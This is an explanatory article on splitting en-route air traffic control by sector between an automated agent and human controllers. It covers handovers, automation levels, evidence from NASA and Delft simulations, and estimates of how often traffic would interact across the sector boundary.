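# Dividing air traffic control by sector between automated agents and human controllers

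## What is an air traffic control sector, and what would a parallel system change?

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart and guide them along their routes. No one person could follow every flight over a busy region, so control centres divide the sky into sectors, which are blocks of airspace with fixed boundaries, and assign one controller or a team of two to each. Dividing control by sector between humans and machines would keep these sectors, but an automated agent would control every flight in one sector while a human controlled every flight in the next. An automated agent is a computer system that decides on instructions and sends them to aircraft without asking a human first. In European centres today, human controllers still make all the decisions. In *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, de Rooij (2025), at Delft University of Technology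 in the Netherlands, examined the idea alongside other ways of sharing traffic and tested it with working controllers in a simulator.

### One flight, several sectors

An airliner's crew speaks first to the control tower, then to approach control, then to area control as the aircraft climbs away from the airport. Area controllers, also called en-route controllers, handle most of the climb, the cruise and the start of the descent. On a long flight the crew crosses many of their sectors and changes radio frequency at each one. De Rooij's research concerns Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which controls traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany. En-route traffic is more predictable than traffic near airports and leaves more time to act, so de Rooij expects en-route control to be the first to reach high levels of automation.

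In *A Roadmap for Transforming Traditional ATCO Teams into Collaborative Human-Machine Teams*, Tobias Finck of the German Aerospace Center puts the average load of a conventional sector at 10 to 15 aircraft at a time. De Rooij gives 20 to 25 for two Maastricht-sized sectors worked as one. When traffic grows, centres split sectors into smaller ones, which require more coordination with neighbouring sectors and leave less room to manoeuvre an aircraft before it reaches the next boundary.

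Two controllers normally share a sector. The executive controller talks to the pilots and issues clearances, which are instructions or permissions to take a new level, heading or route. The coordinating controller, or planner, agrees with neighbouring sectors how each flight will enter and leave. According to De Rooij, the executive has final authority over the sector, but *Executive and Planner Controller*, a page on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, describes the two as equals unless local procedures say otherwise. When traffic is light, one person may do both jobs.

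Controllers spend most of their effort on conflicts. En route, two aircraft must typically stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically (either is enough), and a conflict is a predicted loss of that separation. SKYbrary's *The Area Controller* describes the work as a loop. The controller scans the traffic, giving each aircraft a second or two and trying to leave none unattended for more than a minute. On finding two flights that may come too close, the controller works out how near they will pass, makes a plan and issues the clearances. The usual remedies are a change of level, heading or speed, or a more direct route. Software already warns of possible conflicts up to about 20 minutes ahead, and a separate alarm covers roughly the last two minutes, but the controller still chooses the remedy.

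SKYbrary gives a worked example with an invented flight, IVB995, which is about to enter a sector at 32,000 feet and wants to cruise at 40,000. Before it arrives, the planner sees that another aircraft already occupies 40,000 feet and will leave the sector by the same point, so the planner sets IVB995's exit level at 38,000. A third aircraft will cross IVB995's path at 36,000, so the planner advises an initial climb to only 34,000. When the pilot checks in, the executive clears the flight to 34,000. A few minutes later, the executive sees that IVB995 is climbing fast enough to pass the crossing traffic safely, agrees the change with the planner, and clears it to 38,000.

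The executive notices that the paths of IVB995 and the crossing aircraft diverge beyond the exit point. A more direct route would therefore let IVB995 reach 40,000 feet sooner, but it would also change how the flight enters the next sector. The planner phones the controllers there and gets their approval. The executive then issues the direct route and, once the aircraft at 40,000 feet is safely clear, the last climb.

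Many flights need far fewer exchanges. An aircraft in level cruise that meets no other traffic may exchange just two calls with the sector, one on entering and one on leaving. In the example above, three of the four clearances were changes of level that the two controllers could settle between themselves. The direct route had to be discussed with the neighbouring sector, so this is where an automated agent in that sector would make a difference.

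### What neighbouring sectors agree in advance

A handover is the transfer of responsibility for a flight from one sector to the next. *ATC Unit Coordination* divides it into stages. The transferring side gives notice of the flight, the two sides agree on the conditions, the receiving side accepts them, and control passes. Controllers would have little time for anything else if they had to discuss every flight by telephone, so neighbouring units write standing rules. Rules between two centres are usually in a letter of agreement, while rules between sectors within one centre are normally in its operating manual.

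EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation that also runs the Maastricht centre, publishes a model letter of agreement for units to fill in. The letter, set out in *Common Format Letter of Agreement between ATS Units* (Cojocariu, 2019), lists the routes that cross the boundary between two units. For each route, it gives a coordination point, which both units use as their reference for the transfer, and the levels at which flights should arrive. A flight that fits the list needs no negotiation. If a flight's route, level or crossing point does not fit, the transferring unit must ask for approval. If the receiving unit cannot accept a flight as offered, it must state the conditions on which it would.

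Control normally passes at the boundary, but radio contact should pass earlier so that the receiving controller is already in touch with the crew when taking over. The receiving unit calls the transferring unit about radio contact only if the aircraft fails to appear on the frequency. Units can also agree on silent transfer, in which aircraft cross without any conversation between controllers. One condition is that successive aircraft stay at least an agreed distance apart, with the gap constant or growing. The model leaves the distance blank for the two units to decide.

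Controllers already handle routine traffic across boundaries largely by the kind of written rules a computer could apply. This is an inference from how human units work, since the model letter makes no provision for an automated neighbouring unit.

### Serial and parallel work

Engineers can add a machine to this arrangement in two ways. In a serial system, the machine does part of a task and a human checks, approves or completes it, so both work on the same task. For example, if two flights are converging, the software might propose that one of them climb 1,000 feet. The controller reviews the proposal, and the clearance goes out if the controller accepts it.

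In a parallel system, the human and the machine work side by side, each doing complete tasks. Maastricht is developing one called ARGOS. In one of its planned modes, the computer would control routine flights and the controller would handle the rest. Nobody would approve the computer's clearances one by one, but the controller could take a flight back. The Delft researchers favour parallel work mainly because they expect it to keep controllers practised and alert.

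### Three ways to divide the traffic

A parallel system needs a rule for deciding who controls each flight. Today a flight belongs to the sector it is in, and busy centres may divide a sector further by altitude. De Rooij points out that better data links and trajectory predictions would allow finer divisions, by type of flight, route, onboard equipment, or individual flight.

Part of the inspiration is flight-centric air traffic control, a concept first published in 2001. It abolishes sectors inside a large area and assigns each flight to one controller, who keeps it as it crosses that area. Finck notes that this requires a new tool to assign flights, since a flight's position no longer determines its controller. The tool could assign them based on controllers' workload, traffic flow or conflicts. Flight-centric control was designed for human controllers. Delft researchers ask what happens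 when one of the controllers is a computer, and three answers recur in their work.

| Type of allocation | What decides who controls a flight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sector allocation | The block of airspace it is in | The automated agent has every flight in the western sector and a human has every flight in the eastern one |
| Flow-based allocation | Its traffic stream, or how much it climbs or descends | The automated agent has level overflights and a human has arrivals and departures |
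| Interaction-based allocation | Which other flights it is likely to affect | Two flights on converging paths go to the same agent |

Flow-based and interaction-based allocation are both forms of mixed allocation, in which human-controlled and automated flights share the same airspace. Under either, a human-controlled flight can come into conflict with an automated one in the middle of a sector (a mixed conflict), and somebody then has to decide which agent moves its aircraft.

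In sector allocation, one agent has authority over every flight inside a sector, routine or difficult, and over no flight outside it. When a flight crosses from an automated sector into a human one, authority passes from one agent to the other, and they never share it. This rules out some arrangements that look similar. In single-controller operations, which researchers are working on, automation would replace one member of the two-person team, so a human and a machine would share one sector. ARGOS in the mode described above is also ruled out, because its computer would control some of the flights in a sector and leave the others to the human.

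Authority here means the power to decide on clearances and issue them. Legal responsibility is separate, and de Rooij expects it to stay with people for the foreseeable future, so a person would still be legally responsible for an automated sector.

### The most extreme form of parallelism

De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024), in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, call one fully automated sector beside a fully manual one "the most extreme form of parallelism" in air traffic control. It is the most extreme because the human and the machine divide the airspace as well as the flights. Well inside the manual sector, the controller handles every aircraft that could get in the way, and neither agent has to wait for the other's decision. Under mixed allocation, the two agents divide only the flights, so a controller who wants to climb one aircraft must look out for those the machine controls.

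Near the boundary this breaks down, which is why the same researchers add that true parallelism can only be approximated. Two agents can each keep their own traffic separated and still let two aircraft get too close across the line. Human controllers face the same problem, and international rules address it by limiting how close to the boundary they can steer aircraft. Under the rule Cojocariu reproduces, a controller may not steer an aircraft within 2.5 nautical miles of the sector boundary, except to hand it over or where local arrangements guarantee separation. Two aircraft on opposite sides that both keep this distance are at least 5 miles apart. Where the required separation is greater than 5 miles, the margin is half the required separation.

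Decisions in one sector also affect the next. If IVB995 had left at 38,000 feet, the next controller would have had to handle the rest of its climb. If an agent sends several flights to the same exit point close together, whoever controls the next sector has to manage the bunched traffic, even if every flight was properly separated at the boundary.

The two agents must therefore share some information, and the Delft researchers De Rooij, Tisza and Borst treat the right amount as the main design problem. Sharing too little leaves each agent unprepared for the traffic the other sends, while sharing too much makes keeping each other informed a job in itself. Letters of agreement reduce the overlap by limiting the places where flights interact, but their fixed crossing points and levels can keep aircraft off their best routes. Controllers of adjacent sectors today also sit side by side or have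 a direct telephone line, and can notice when a colleague is struggling. A computer has no ready equivalent. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst argue that poor communication would make the agents compensate for each other, temporarily pushing them back towards serial work. They base this on earlier research into teams and on current practice, and did not measure it at the boundary of an automated sector.

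### Where an automated sector stands on the European scale

The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025), the roadmap for modernising Europe's air traffic management, grades automation by level. At Level 0, the software gathers and analyses information and the human makes every decision. At Level 1, it offers options. At Level 2, it proposes the best solution for the human to approve or replace, which is a clear case of serial work. At Level 3, it chooses and acts by itself while a controller supervises and can overrule it. At Level 4, called "confined automation", it makes all decisions and carries them out "within the confines of a predefined scope", and prompts a human to supervise when it is about to leave that scope.

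An automated sector belongs at Level 4 because the automation is confined to the sector's boundary. De Rooij also illustrates Level 4 with a sector that runs at a higher level than its neighbour. The boundary would probably not be the only limit. De Rooij draws a parallel with driverless taxis, which may operate only in certain districts and in certain weather, and an approval for an automated sector could carry similar limits on weather or traffic. Levels 3 and 4 differ in supervision. If a controller watched the automated sector and corrected its clearances, the sector would be at Level 3, since by the plan's definition any human intervention brings the system down to that level.

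The scale ends at Level 4 in the 2025 edition, but some older descriptions include a Level 5, full automation with no human operator. De Rooij writes in the Delft thesis that the new edition has dropped Level 5, yet includes it in tables of the 2025 levels, explaining that it marks the highest theoretical level. The previous edition, from 2020, did have a Level 5, though according to de Rooij it was foreseen only for drone traffic.

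Under the current plan, even a fully automated sector has a human in a role that the SESAR Joint Undertaking calls "safeguarder". The plan puts European air traffic management still at Level 0 in 2030, at Level 2 by 2035, and at Level 4 by 2045, with Level 4 limited to certain phases of flight.

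## Why give an automated agent a whole sector instead of some of the controller's tasks?

Most automation in air traffic control is introduced one task at a time, much as the lower levels of the European scale describe. Each new function applies to every flight in the airspace and leaves the controller with a little less to do. De Rooij calls this a function-based strategy. In a constraint-based strategy, engineers instead automate all of the tasks at once, but only within narrow limits, such as one group of flights or one block of airspace, and widen the limits as the technology matures. An automated sector is a constraint-based design whose main limit is the sector's boundary. Much of the case for it rests on the problems with automating task by task.

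### How a controller becomes a supervisor

If software proposes a solution to every conflict, the controller has to look at the two flights, the traffic around them and where each is going before accepting it. That is most of the work of solving the conflict unaided. De Rooij argues that checking a solution can take longer than finding one, and compares the software to a trainee whose instructor has to sit alongside. Controllers also differ in style, so they may dislike a safe proposal because they would have solved the conflict another way.

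If the software carries out its own solutions, the controller mostly watches instead of approving each one. People are bad at taking over a task they have not been doing. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this and related problems as the "ironies of automation". Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the hardest cases. The operator then has to handle those cases with little warning, out of practice, and with a poor grasp of a situation the machine has been handling.

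When air traffic collapsed during the COVID-19 pandemic, controllers had too little work, even though no machine had taken over their tasks. According to de Rooij, they reported that their skills had slipped and that they needed extra simulator time to stay ready for heavy traffic.

*The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), by an expert panel of the US National Research Council, lists creative problem-solving among controllers' strengths and watching for rare, unexpected events among their weaknesses. Supervising a reliable machine mainly requires that kind of watching. Morale may also suffer. Rieth, a researcher quoted in Aviation Today's *How Increasing Levels of Automation Impact Air Traffic Controllers* (2022), said that controllers are more likely to feel a loss of autonomy and competence once automation moves from supplying information to making decisions.

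### What happened when controllers monitored

De Rooij's evidence includes an experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) that compared active control with passive monitoring. Eighteen controllers handled moderate and heavy traffic in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots take more responsibility for choosing routes and staying apart. Metzger and Parasuraman measured how accurately and how early the controllers detected conflicts, how they managed handovers, how hard they felt they were working, and how well they remembered aircraft positions. Controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they only monitored, and also when traffic was heavy.

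In free flight the controller gives up authority to pilots, so Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment did not test supervision of a computer. The National Research Council suggested that losing authority to pilots and losing it to a computer may affect controllers similarly. But Metzger and Parasuraman concluded that controllers should keep authority over separation, which is the opposite of automating a sector. Their result is evidence against having controllers monitor, but it does not settle whether controllers should do the work themselves or be relieved of the monitoring too.

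*Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, Homola and colleagues, 2011) describes a larger NASA simulation, run in early 2010, in which a computer was responsible for separation. Twelve controllers took turns at eight high-altitude sectors in the central United States, in three-hour runs on four afternoons. The automation searched for conflicts and sent its solutions straight to the aircraft if they required no more than a 60-degree turn, a 50-knot change of speed or a level change of about 2,000 feet. When a conflict was less than three minutes away, a separate program ordered an emergency turn. The controllers supervised, solved the conflicts that the automation passed to them, steered flights around storms and kept arrivals on schedule. Traffic in one sector rose above 60 aircraft, when the limit for these sectors at the time was 18.

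Without intervention, the traffic scripts would have led to 1,450 losses of separation, and 42 actually occurred. The study had no comparison run with manual control, which would hardly have been possible with so many aircraft, so it cannot show how much better or worse supervision was than manual control. When there were no storms and few arrivals to schedule, participants found supervising "dull and boring" and said they "never had to step in". Bad weather made it intense, and reported workload followed the weather and the arrival schedule more closely than the number of aircraft.

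These supervisors were busy overall. *Allocation of Functions in a Far-Term Air Traffic Control Environment*, by Homola, Martin and colleagues, analyses the same simulation and reports that controllers accounted for 69% of the 7,296 clearances, or nearly one a minute in each sector. Most of these were for meeting the schedule, avoiding storms or returning aircraft to their routes, and only 8% were purely for avoiding conflicts. The controllers rated the acceptability of their role at 4.33 out of 5. They also said that it would have been "almost impossible" to spot an imminent conflict without the automation. This means that they could not have checked the automation's work, although the difficulty is no sign of lost skill in traffic this dense.

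The causes of the 42 losses matter more for the choice between dividing work by task and by sector. In their initial analysis, Prevot and colleagues could assign several causes to one loss. Late or missing conflict detection contributed to 64% of the losses, and the aftermath of emergency turns to 24%. In 12%, the controller and the automation both tried to solve the problem and their solutions clashed. One participant complained that the automation would turn an aircraft that was already turning to avoid traffic. Giving one agent the whole sector should remove these clashes, which contributed to about five of the losses. It would not fix the late or missed detections involved in about 27 losses, and no controller would be there to catch conflicts the agent missed or detected late.

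That inference comes from a prototype more than fifteen years old, and Prevot and colleagues expected larger safety margins to prevent many of the milder losses. Both they and Homola and colleagues attributed much of the trouble to climbing or descending aircraft, whose paths are harder to predict. The automation let these aircraft start their climbs and descents without involving the controller. Participants who wanted some of the work back most often asked to approve climbs and descents.

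### Skipping the stages in between

One way to avoid the problems of sharing a task is to give all of it to either a person or a machine. Young and Stanton (2023), whose idea de Rooij adopts, propose that people keep a task until a machine can do it with no human involvement, then hand it over in one step. They call this the "cliff-edge" principle. Applied strictly to air traffic control, it would delay higher automation for decades, because a machine would first have to handle every kind of traffic and weather. A constraint-based strategy shortens the delay because the machine only has to be good enough within its limits.

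De Rooij points out that car makers have taken both routes. Tesla gradually added automated functions to cars that still had a driver. Companies such as Waymo gave up on self-driving cars that need a human ready to take over, and moved directly to driverless taxis that operate only in restricted areas. Driverless airport trains have worked on a similar principle for decades, often on their own tracks.

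The driverless taxis suggest that a company can skip the stage at which a human must take over at short notice. They are a weaker guide to dividing airspace by sector, because inside their permitted area they share the streets with human drivers and pedestrians, which is closer to mixed allocation. A train on its own track is more like an automated sector, but it stays on the track, whereas flights constantly enter a sector from one neighbour and leave it for another. Unlike aircraft in flight, taxis and trains can also stop when something goes wrong.

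Researchers disagree about whether intermediate levels of automation are the worst. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) explored them as a way to keep operators involved and aware of the situation, and so reduce the problems that Bainbridge described. De Rooij cites an air traffic control experiment by Martin and colleagues (2016) in which full automation led to worse overall performance than an intermediate level involving both human and machine.

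That finding is the most direct evidence here against an automated sector, because it concerns the performance of the whole system and not just the human's part. How strong the evidence is depends on why full automation did worse. Better software could reverse the result if the software was simply poor at solving conflicts, but if the human contributed something the software lacked, a sector without a human would lose it.

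Another NASA study suggests that adding automation in stages affects controllers unevenly. In *Investigating the Complexity of Transitioning Separation Assurance Tools into NextGen*, Gomez, Martin and colleagues (2013) introduced separation automation in stages and asked controllers about workload, awareness and acceptability. The answers matched the predictions in three of the four conditions, but not in the third, labelled "Moderate". A centre therefore cannot assume that each added function will change the job in the way the last one did, though the study does not show that it should skip the intermediate stages.

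The National Research Council recommended introducing automation gradually and keeping it at a low level for decisions with uncertain results. It considered it fairly safe to automate the decision to hand a flight to another controller, but was more cautious about clearances, because a pilot may be unable to comply with one or may follow it incorrectly. An automated sector conflicts with the advice on uncertain decisions, since the agent has to issue clearances from its first day. A centre could still introduce automation gradually by starting with one undemanding sector and slowly adding others.

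Controllers could also choose how much to automate and change the setting as they work, which is called adaptable automation. According to de Rooij, the US Federal Aviation Administration recommends it over a fixed level, and a 2024 study by Rieth and colleagues with 126 controllers reached the same conclusion. It leaves people in charge, but deciding what to delegate is extra work, and people tend to keep the interesting tasks even when the machine is better at them. De Rooij concludes that some flights should be automated completely, and that for the rest controllers should get better information but still make the decisions.

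### What a whole sector is expected to add

The argument so far supports giving an automated agent complete flights, and De Rooij makes it for a subset of flights within a shared sector. The case for giving the agent every flight in a sector depends on four expected benefits, which are largely inferences.

The first reason is that giving the agent a whole sector makes it clear who is responsible for each flight. In a shared sector, the controller has to keep track of which flights the automation is handling. When the agent has its own sector, the controller can tell from an aircraft's position, except around a handover. De Rooij, drawing on earlier work by Endsley, expects a clear separation of responsibilities to prevent confusion about what the automation is doing.

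The NASA controllers' comments show when responsibility could still become unclear. Homola and colleagues asked whether a controller who intervenes in a conflict should become responsible for it. Sixteen of the 18 responses were yes, and the other two were blank. But in their comments, some participants made an exception for problems that the computer hands over too late to fix. One called a minute or two's notice "a VERY grey area". An automated sector avoids such disputes only as long as the agent hands none of its traffic to a human controller.

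A single agent can also plan all the traffic in the sector together. Moving one aircraft out of a conflict may put it in the way of a third, and an agent that controls all three can choose moves that work for all of them. If a human controls the third aircraft, the agent has to guess what the human intends. The clashing solutions in the NASA simulation are one sign that this matters. *Automation and Human Factors in future Air Traffic Management*, a preliminary study, provides another. Seven controllers worked manually, with full automation, and with automation that they could override. They rated manual work as more demanding than full automation, and in interviews they described difficulties with the mixture of automated and manually guided aircraft. These results are only suggestive because the study was small and exploratory. Interaction-based allocation also aims for much the same benefit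 without giving the agent the whole sector.

The third expected benefit is that an agent could be tested and approved for one sector without being approved for any other. A sector has known routes, levels and crossing points, and engineers could replay its past traffic to see how the agent handles it. But keeping the agent to one sector narrows the range of traffic more than the range of unexpected events. The National Research Council warned that reliability estimates leave out failures that no analyst thought of, and gave the example of a construction worker who cut the power to New York's approach control with a backhoe. De Rooij's simulations had no wind, emergencies or pilot requests, so good performance in them is weak evidence that an agent is ready for a real sector.

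Finally, controllers in neighboring sectors would still do the whole job, so they should keep their general skills, though they would become less familiar with the automated sector. This benefit most directly addresses Bainbridge's concern about skill loss. Neither Metzger and Parasuraman nor the NASA team tested it, since neither placed a fully automated sector beside a manual one.

Giving an automated agent a whole sector may do more for controllers' skill and interest in the job than for their ability to take over. De Rooij wanted to allocate flights so that whenever a human has to act, they already have the relevant flights in mind. Sector allocation works against this, because if the agent fails, the neighbouring controller inherits flights they have not been following.

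### Does someone still have to watch?

The neighbouring controller benefits less if he or she must also monitor the automated sector. A European research project described on CORDIS, the EU's research database, started from the premise that a human has to monitor automation because engineers often cannot guarantee that it is error-free. The project description lists inattention, loss of awareness and, in the long run, loss of skill as consequences of this monitoring. If the premise holds for an automated sector, whoever supervises it is back in the role that Metzger and Parasuraman found harmful to conflict detection, and the system is serial again despite the separate sectors.

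Level 4 of Europe's master plan avoids constant supervision by relying on the automation to alert a human when one is needed. That could work for limits that the machine can measure, such as the number of aircraft or the approach of a storm. It would not have helped with most of the losses of separation in the NASA simulation. Homola and colleagues found that in all 42 cases the automation detected the conflict three minutes ahead at most, or not at all, so a human relying on its alerts would have learned of the conflict late or received no warning.

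One remedy is a second automated system that checks the first, which Maastricht plans for ARGOS. Another is to design requests for human input more carefully. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* describes a concept in which the system identifies a need for human input, determines whether, when and how to present the information, and carries out the solution once the human has responded. The timing adapts to the situation, while the amount of detail stays fixed so that the human knows what to expect. This is meant to spare people constant monitoring and stressful surprises. The concept still depends on detecting when the human is needed.

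Until a centre trusts such safeguards, it could assign a separate person to supervise the automated sector. The neighbouring controller could then work undisturbed, but the centre would save less on staff, and the supervisor would face the problems that Bainbridge described. In General Aviation News (2009), the psychologist Arathi Sethumadhavan warned that controllers come to rely too heavily on full automation and struggle to take back control when it fails. Having one supervisor cover several automated sectors would save more on staff but leave less attention for each sector. If the automation failed in all of them at once, that person would have to take over unfamiliar traffic in several sectors.

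## How often would the two agents' traffic still interact?

An automated sector leaves its neighbours undisturbed only if flights on opposite sides of the boundary seldom affect each other. The Delft paper *Flight-Based Control Allocation* counts two flights as interacting when their paths conflict or when one limits how a controller could move the other. For example, an aircraft 40 miles from a climbing flight may pose no danger to it but still occupy the level its crew wants. There seems to be no published count of such interactions around an automated sector, but geometry and conflict-prediction models give a rough idea of how often they would occur.

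### Random allocation as a yardstick

Suppose that a centre assigns flights at random, giving a share p to the automated agent and the rest to the human controller. When two flights interact, the probability that the automated agent has the first and the human has the second is p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so the two agents split 2p(1 − p) of interacting pairs. This share is 50% when the automated agent has half the flights and 32% when it has a fifth.

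The smaller the share of flights that are automated, the more of an automated flight's interactions are with human-controlled flights. When a fifth of flights are automated, 80% are. Two aircraft 10 miles apart are as likely to be controlled by different agents as two that are 60 miles apart.

Random allocation is only a baseline for judging how much a boundary helps. Nobody proposes allocating flights that way, and interaction-based allocation is meant to produce fewer mixed pairs than random allocation would.

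### Two square sectors

The calculation below is an original illustration, not a published result. It assumes two adjoining square sectors, each 100 nautical miles on a side, one controlled by an automated agent and the other by a human. Traffic is evenly spread, and altitude is ignored. Two aircraft are a distance d apart in a random direction, with components a across the boundary and b along it.

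For both aircraft to be inside the two sectors, the first can be anywhere in a rectangle measuring (200 − a) by (100 − b) miles. The boundary runs between the two aircraft in only a(100 − b) of those square miles. Over all directions, the share of pairs that the boundary splits is

average of a(100 − b) ÷ average of (200 − a)(100 − b).

In a random direction, a and b each average 2d/π, and their product averages d²/π. The share is therefore

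(200d − d²) ÷ (20,000π − 600d + d²),

which holds for distances up to 100 miles. Real sectors usually have neighbours on several sides, so the table also gives a figure for an automated sector with human sectors all around it. That figure is the chance that another aircraft, at a given distance from an automated flight, is under human control.

| Distance apart | Flying time at 450 knots | Pairs split, two sectors | Chance the other aircraft is human-controlled, surrounded sector |
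|---|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | 1.3 minutes | 3% | 12% |
| 20 miles | 2.7 minutes | 7% | 24% |
| 40 miles | 5.3 minutes | 16% | 46% |
| 60 miles | 8 minutes | 28% | 65% |
| 84 miles | 11.2 minutes | 50% | 84% |

Sector allocation therefore separates the agents well for immediate conflicts but much less well for planning. At 10 miles, the boundary splits 3% of pairs, compared with 50% if each flight were assigned at random. By 84 miles, sector allocation no longer has an advantage. Smaller sectors lose the advantage at shorter distances, because the result depends on the distance as a fraction of the sector's width. With 50-mile sides, the boundary splits 7% of pairs at 10 miles.

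### How far ahead controllers look

Most of a controller's work happens at the longer distances. De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022) describe the job in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, drawing on earlier research and on watching two Maastricht controllers for two hours each. Controllers start looking for conflicts while a flight is still under the previous sector's control, and they find and solve most of them when the pilot first calls in. One Maastricht tool warns of a loss of separation up to six minutes ahead. Another draws a line from each aircraft to its predicted position up to eight minutes ahead.

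An aircraft at 450 knots flies 60 miles in eight minutes, but two aircraft flying head-on at that speed close a 60-mile gap in four. Six minutes before meeting, they are 90 miles apart, and at that distance 58% of pairs are on opposite sides of the boundary. EUROCONTROL's *Operational Safety Study* (2015) reports that some planning tools look up to 30 minutes ahead, which is 225 miles of flight at 450 knots.

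Looking further ahead can also involve a third sector. Cabrall (2010) points out in *Aircraft Deconfliction Responsibility Across En Route Sectors in NextGen Separation Assurance* that software may find a conflict between aircraft in two different sectors that will happen in a third. If one of the three sectors is automated, the neighbours need a rule for which agent acts before the software raises the alert.

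### From nearby pairs to conflicts

Two aircraft can be close together without being in conflict. Researchers often estimate the number of conflicts by treating aircraft like molecules in a gas and multiplying the number of pairs by the chance that any one pair is in conflict. *Analyzing the Effect of Traffic Scenario Properties on Conflict Count Models* (Sunil, Þórðarson and colleagues, 2018) tested such a model against simulated traffic. The model was 97.6% accurate when aircraft were evenly spread and flew at equal speeds in random directions.

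Their version for uneven traffic divides the airspace into areas and adds up the conflicts within each area and between areas. The same method works for sectors. With 12 aircraft in each of the two squares, 132 pairs of aircraft are in the same sector and 144 pairs are split across the boundary. More than half of all pairs are therefore handled by different agents, and sector allocation helps only because most of those pairs are too far apart to conflict soon.

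Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2008), in *Applications of a Macroscopic Model for En Route Sector Capacity*, give a formula for the number of new conflicts per hour:

2N² × H × V × S ÷ Q.

N is the number of aircraft, H and V are the required horizontal and vertical separations, S is the average relative speed between pairs of aircraft, and Q is the volume of airspace. Suppose the two squares are 12,000 feet deep and hold 24 aircraft in total, all flying level at 450 knots in random directions. S is then about 573 knots, and the formula gives about 14 conflicts an hour.

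If the agents deal with each conflict when the aircraft are 60 miles apart, the two aircraft are on opposite sides of the boundary in about four of the 14 conflicts. If the agents wait until the aircraft are 10 miles apart, this happens about once every two hours, but two aircraft flying head-on are then 20 seconds from losing separation. If half the flights were allocated at random instead, seven of the 14 conflicts would involve one aircraft from each agent, whatever the distance.

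These numbers depend on the assumption that aircraft fly in random directions. Welch and colleagues found that an average closing speed of 200 knots and a horizontal margin of 7 miles suited busy American airspace better, because much of the traffic there flies in organised streams. With their values, the total falls from 14 conflicts an hour to about seven.

### Where real traffic differs

Air traffic is not spread evenly. When Sunil and Þórðarson's team concentrated aircraft in the middle of the airspace, they found 1.7 to 2.1 times as many conflicts as the even-traffic model predicted. A busy spot in the middle of the automated sector would leave most of these extra conflicts to one agent, while a busy spot on the boundary would split many of them between the two agents. According to the SKYbrary article *Conflicts with Adjacent Sectors*, busy spots sometimes lie too close to a boundary,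 especially in free route airspace, where crews can plan direct routes instead of following fixed airways.

On fixed routes, conflicts cluster where streams cross or merge. *An Analytical Methodology for Quantifying Airspace Conflict Rate and Complexity* (Kendall and Clarke, 2026) models this for level traffic in small hexagonal cells. If two streams cross at right angles at 458 knots, aircraft must reach the crossing point at least 56 seconds apart to stay 5 miles apart. In light traffic, cells with three entry and three exit routes produced fewer conflicts per aircraft than cells with seven of each, but in heavy traffic they produced more, because aircraft on the same few routes began to run out of room. Kendall and Clarke treat each cell separately and calculate upper limits, which in one check exceeded simulated results by up to about 24%.

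Their model suggests that, for an automated sector, the position of a few crossing points could matter more than the length of the boundary. A route that runs alongside the boundary is also a problem, because each flight on it may spend many minutes close to traffic on the other side. The square sectors contain no such route because their flights travel in random directions.

The flat example's largest omission is climbing and descending traffic. Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues (*Three-Dimensional Conflict Count Models for Unstructured and Layered Airspace Designs*, 2018) simulated a design in which each level was reserved for cruising aircraft flying in similar directions. Climbing and descending aircraft were a minority of the traffic but were involved in 77.8% of the conflicts. Controllers also leave these aircraft more room because they are less predictable. In the model by Welch and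 colleagues, the vertical margin that best fitted real traffic grew from 1,000 feet when every aircraft was level to about 2,700 feet when every aircraft was changing level, which alone makes the predicted number of conflicts 2.7 times as high. The flat example also leaves out flights that climb through the floor or ceiling of a sector.

Letters of agreement, however, remove many of the interactions that evenly spread traffic would produce. *AirTrafficGen* (2025), which describes a system for generating practice traffic, follows the custom that sectors hand flights over free of immediate problems. Its scenarios keep each flight clear of relevant traffic for at least two minutes after it enters a sector, or 15 miles at 450 knots. The 3% at 10 miles is therefore probably too high for well-organised traffic. The 28% at 60 miles should fall less, because whoever controls the sending sector still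 has to check traffic across the boundary to hand flights over without problems.

### Incidents at today's boundaries

Conflicts across a sector boundary may be few, but they are among the more dangerous. EUROCONTROL reviewed serious incidents with six air traffic service providers, then named the detection of conflicts with adjacent sectors as one of its top five safety priorities for 2013. It kept this priority for 2014 and then studied 22 incidents, four of them in oceanic airspace.

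In about half of the losses of separation, a controller had told the crew to change frequency too early, while the aircraft was still well inside the sector, so the controller responsible for the airspace could no longer reach the crew immediately. In about a third, an aircraft entered the next sector without any coordination. In one case, the controller of a low sector agreed on a fast climb with the high sector but forgot the sector in between. Misunderstood or incomplete coordination contributed to about a quarter of the losses.

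SKYbrary's *Loss of Separation at Sector Boundaries* adds that the aircraft involved are usually on different frequencies, so no single controller can instruct both crews directly. EUROCONTROL studied only incidents involving adjacent sectors, so its figures don't measure what share of all conflicts crosses a boundary, but they do show that a low share would not mean a low risk, because a boundary makes the usual ways of resolving a conflict less effective. An automated agent would not forget a sector on its list, but it could still send a flight into a neighbour's traffic if its plan or information was wrong.

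### Every crossing is a change of agent

Besides dealing with conflicts, the two agents have to hand over every flight that crosses the boundary, even if no other aircraft is near it.

In the square sectors, a flight going straight in a random direction covers 79 miles on average and stays for ten and a half minutes. With 12 aircraft in a sector at any time, about 69 enter and 69 leave every hour. A quarter of them use each side, so about 34 flights an hour cross the shared boundary in either direction, compared with about four conflicts that the boundary splits at 60 miles. If human sectors surrounded an automated one, flights would change agent about 137 times an hour at its boundaries. Under mixed allocation, a flight could keep the same type of agent from one sector to the next.

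Sunil and Ellerbroek's simulations confirmed that conflicts rise with the square of the number of aircraft, while crossings rise only in proportion to it. Doubling the traffic in the example would double the crossings to about 69 an hour and quadruple the conflicts split at 60 miles to about 15.

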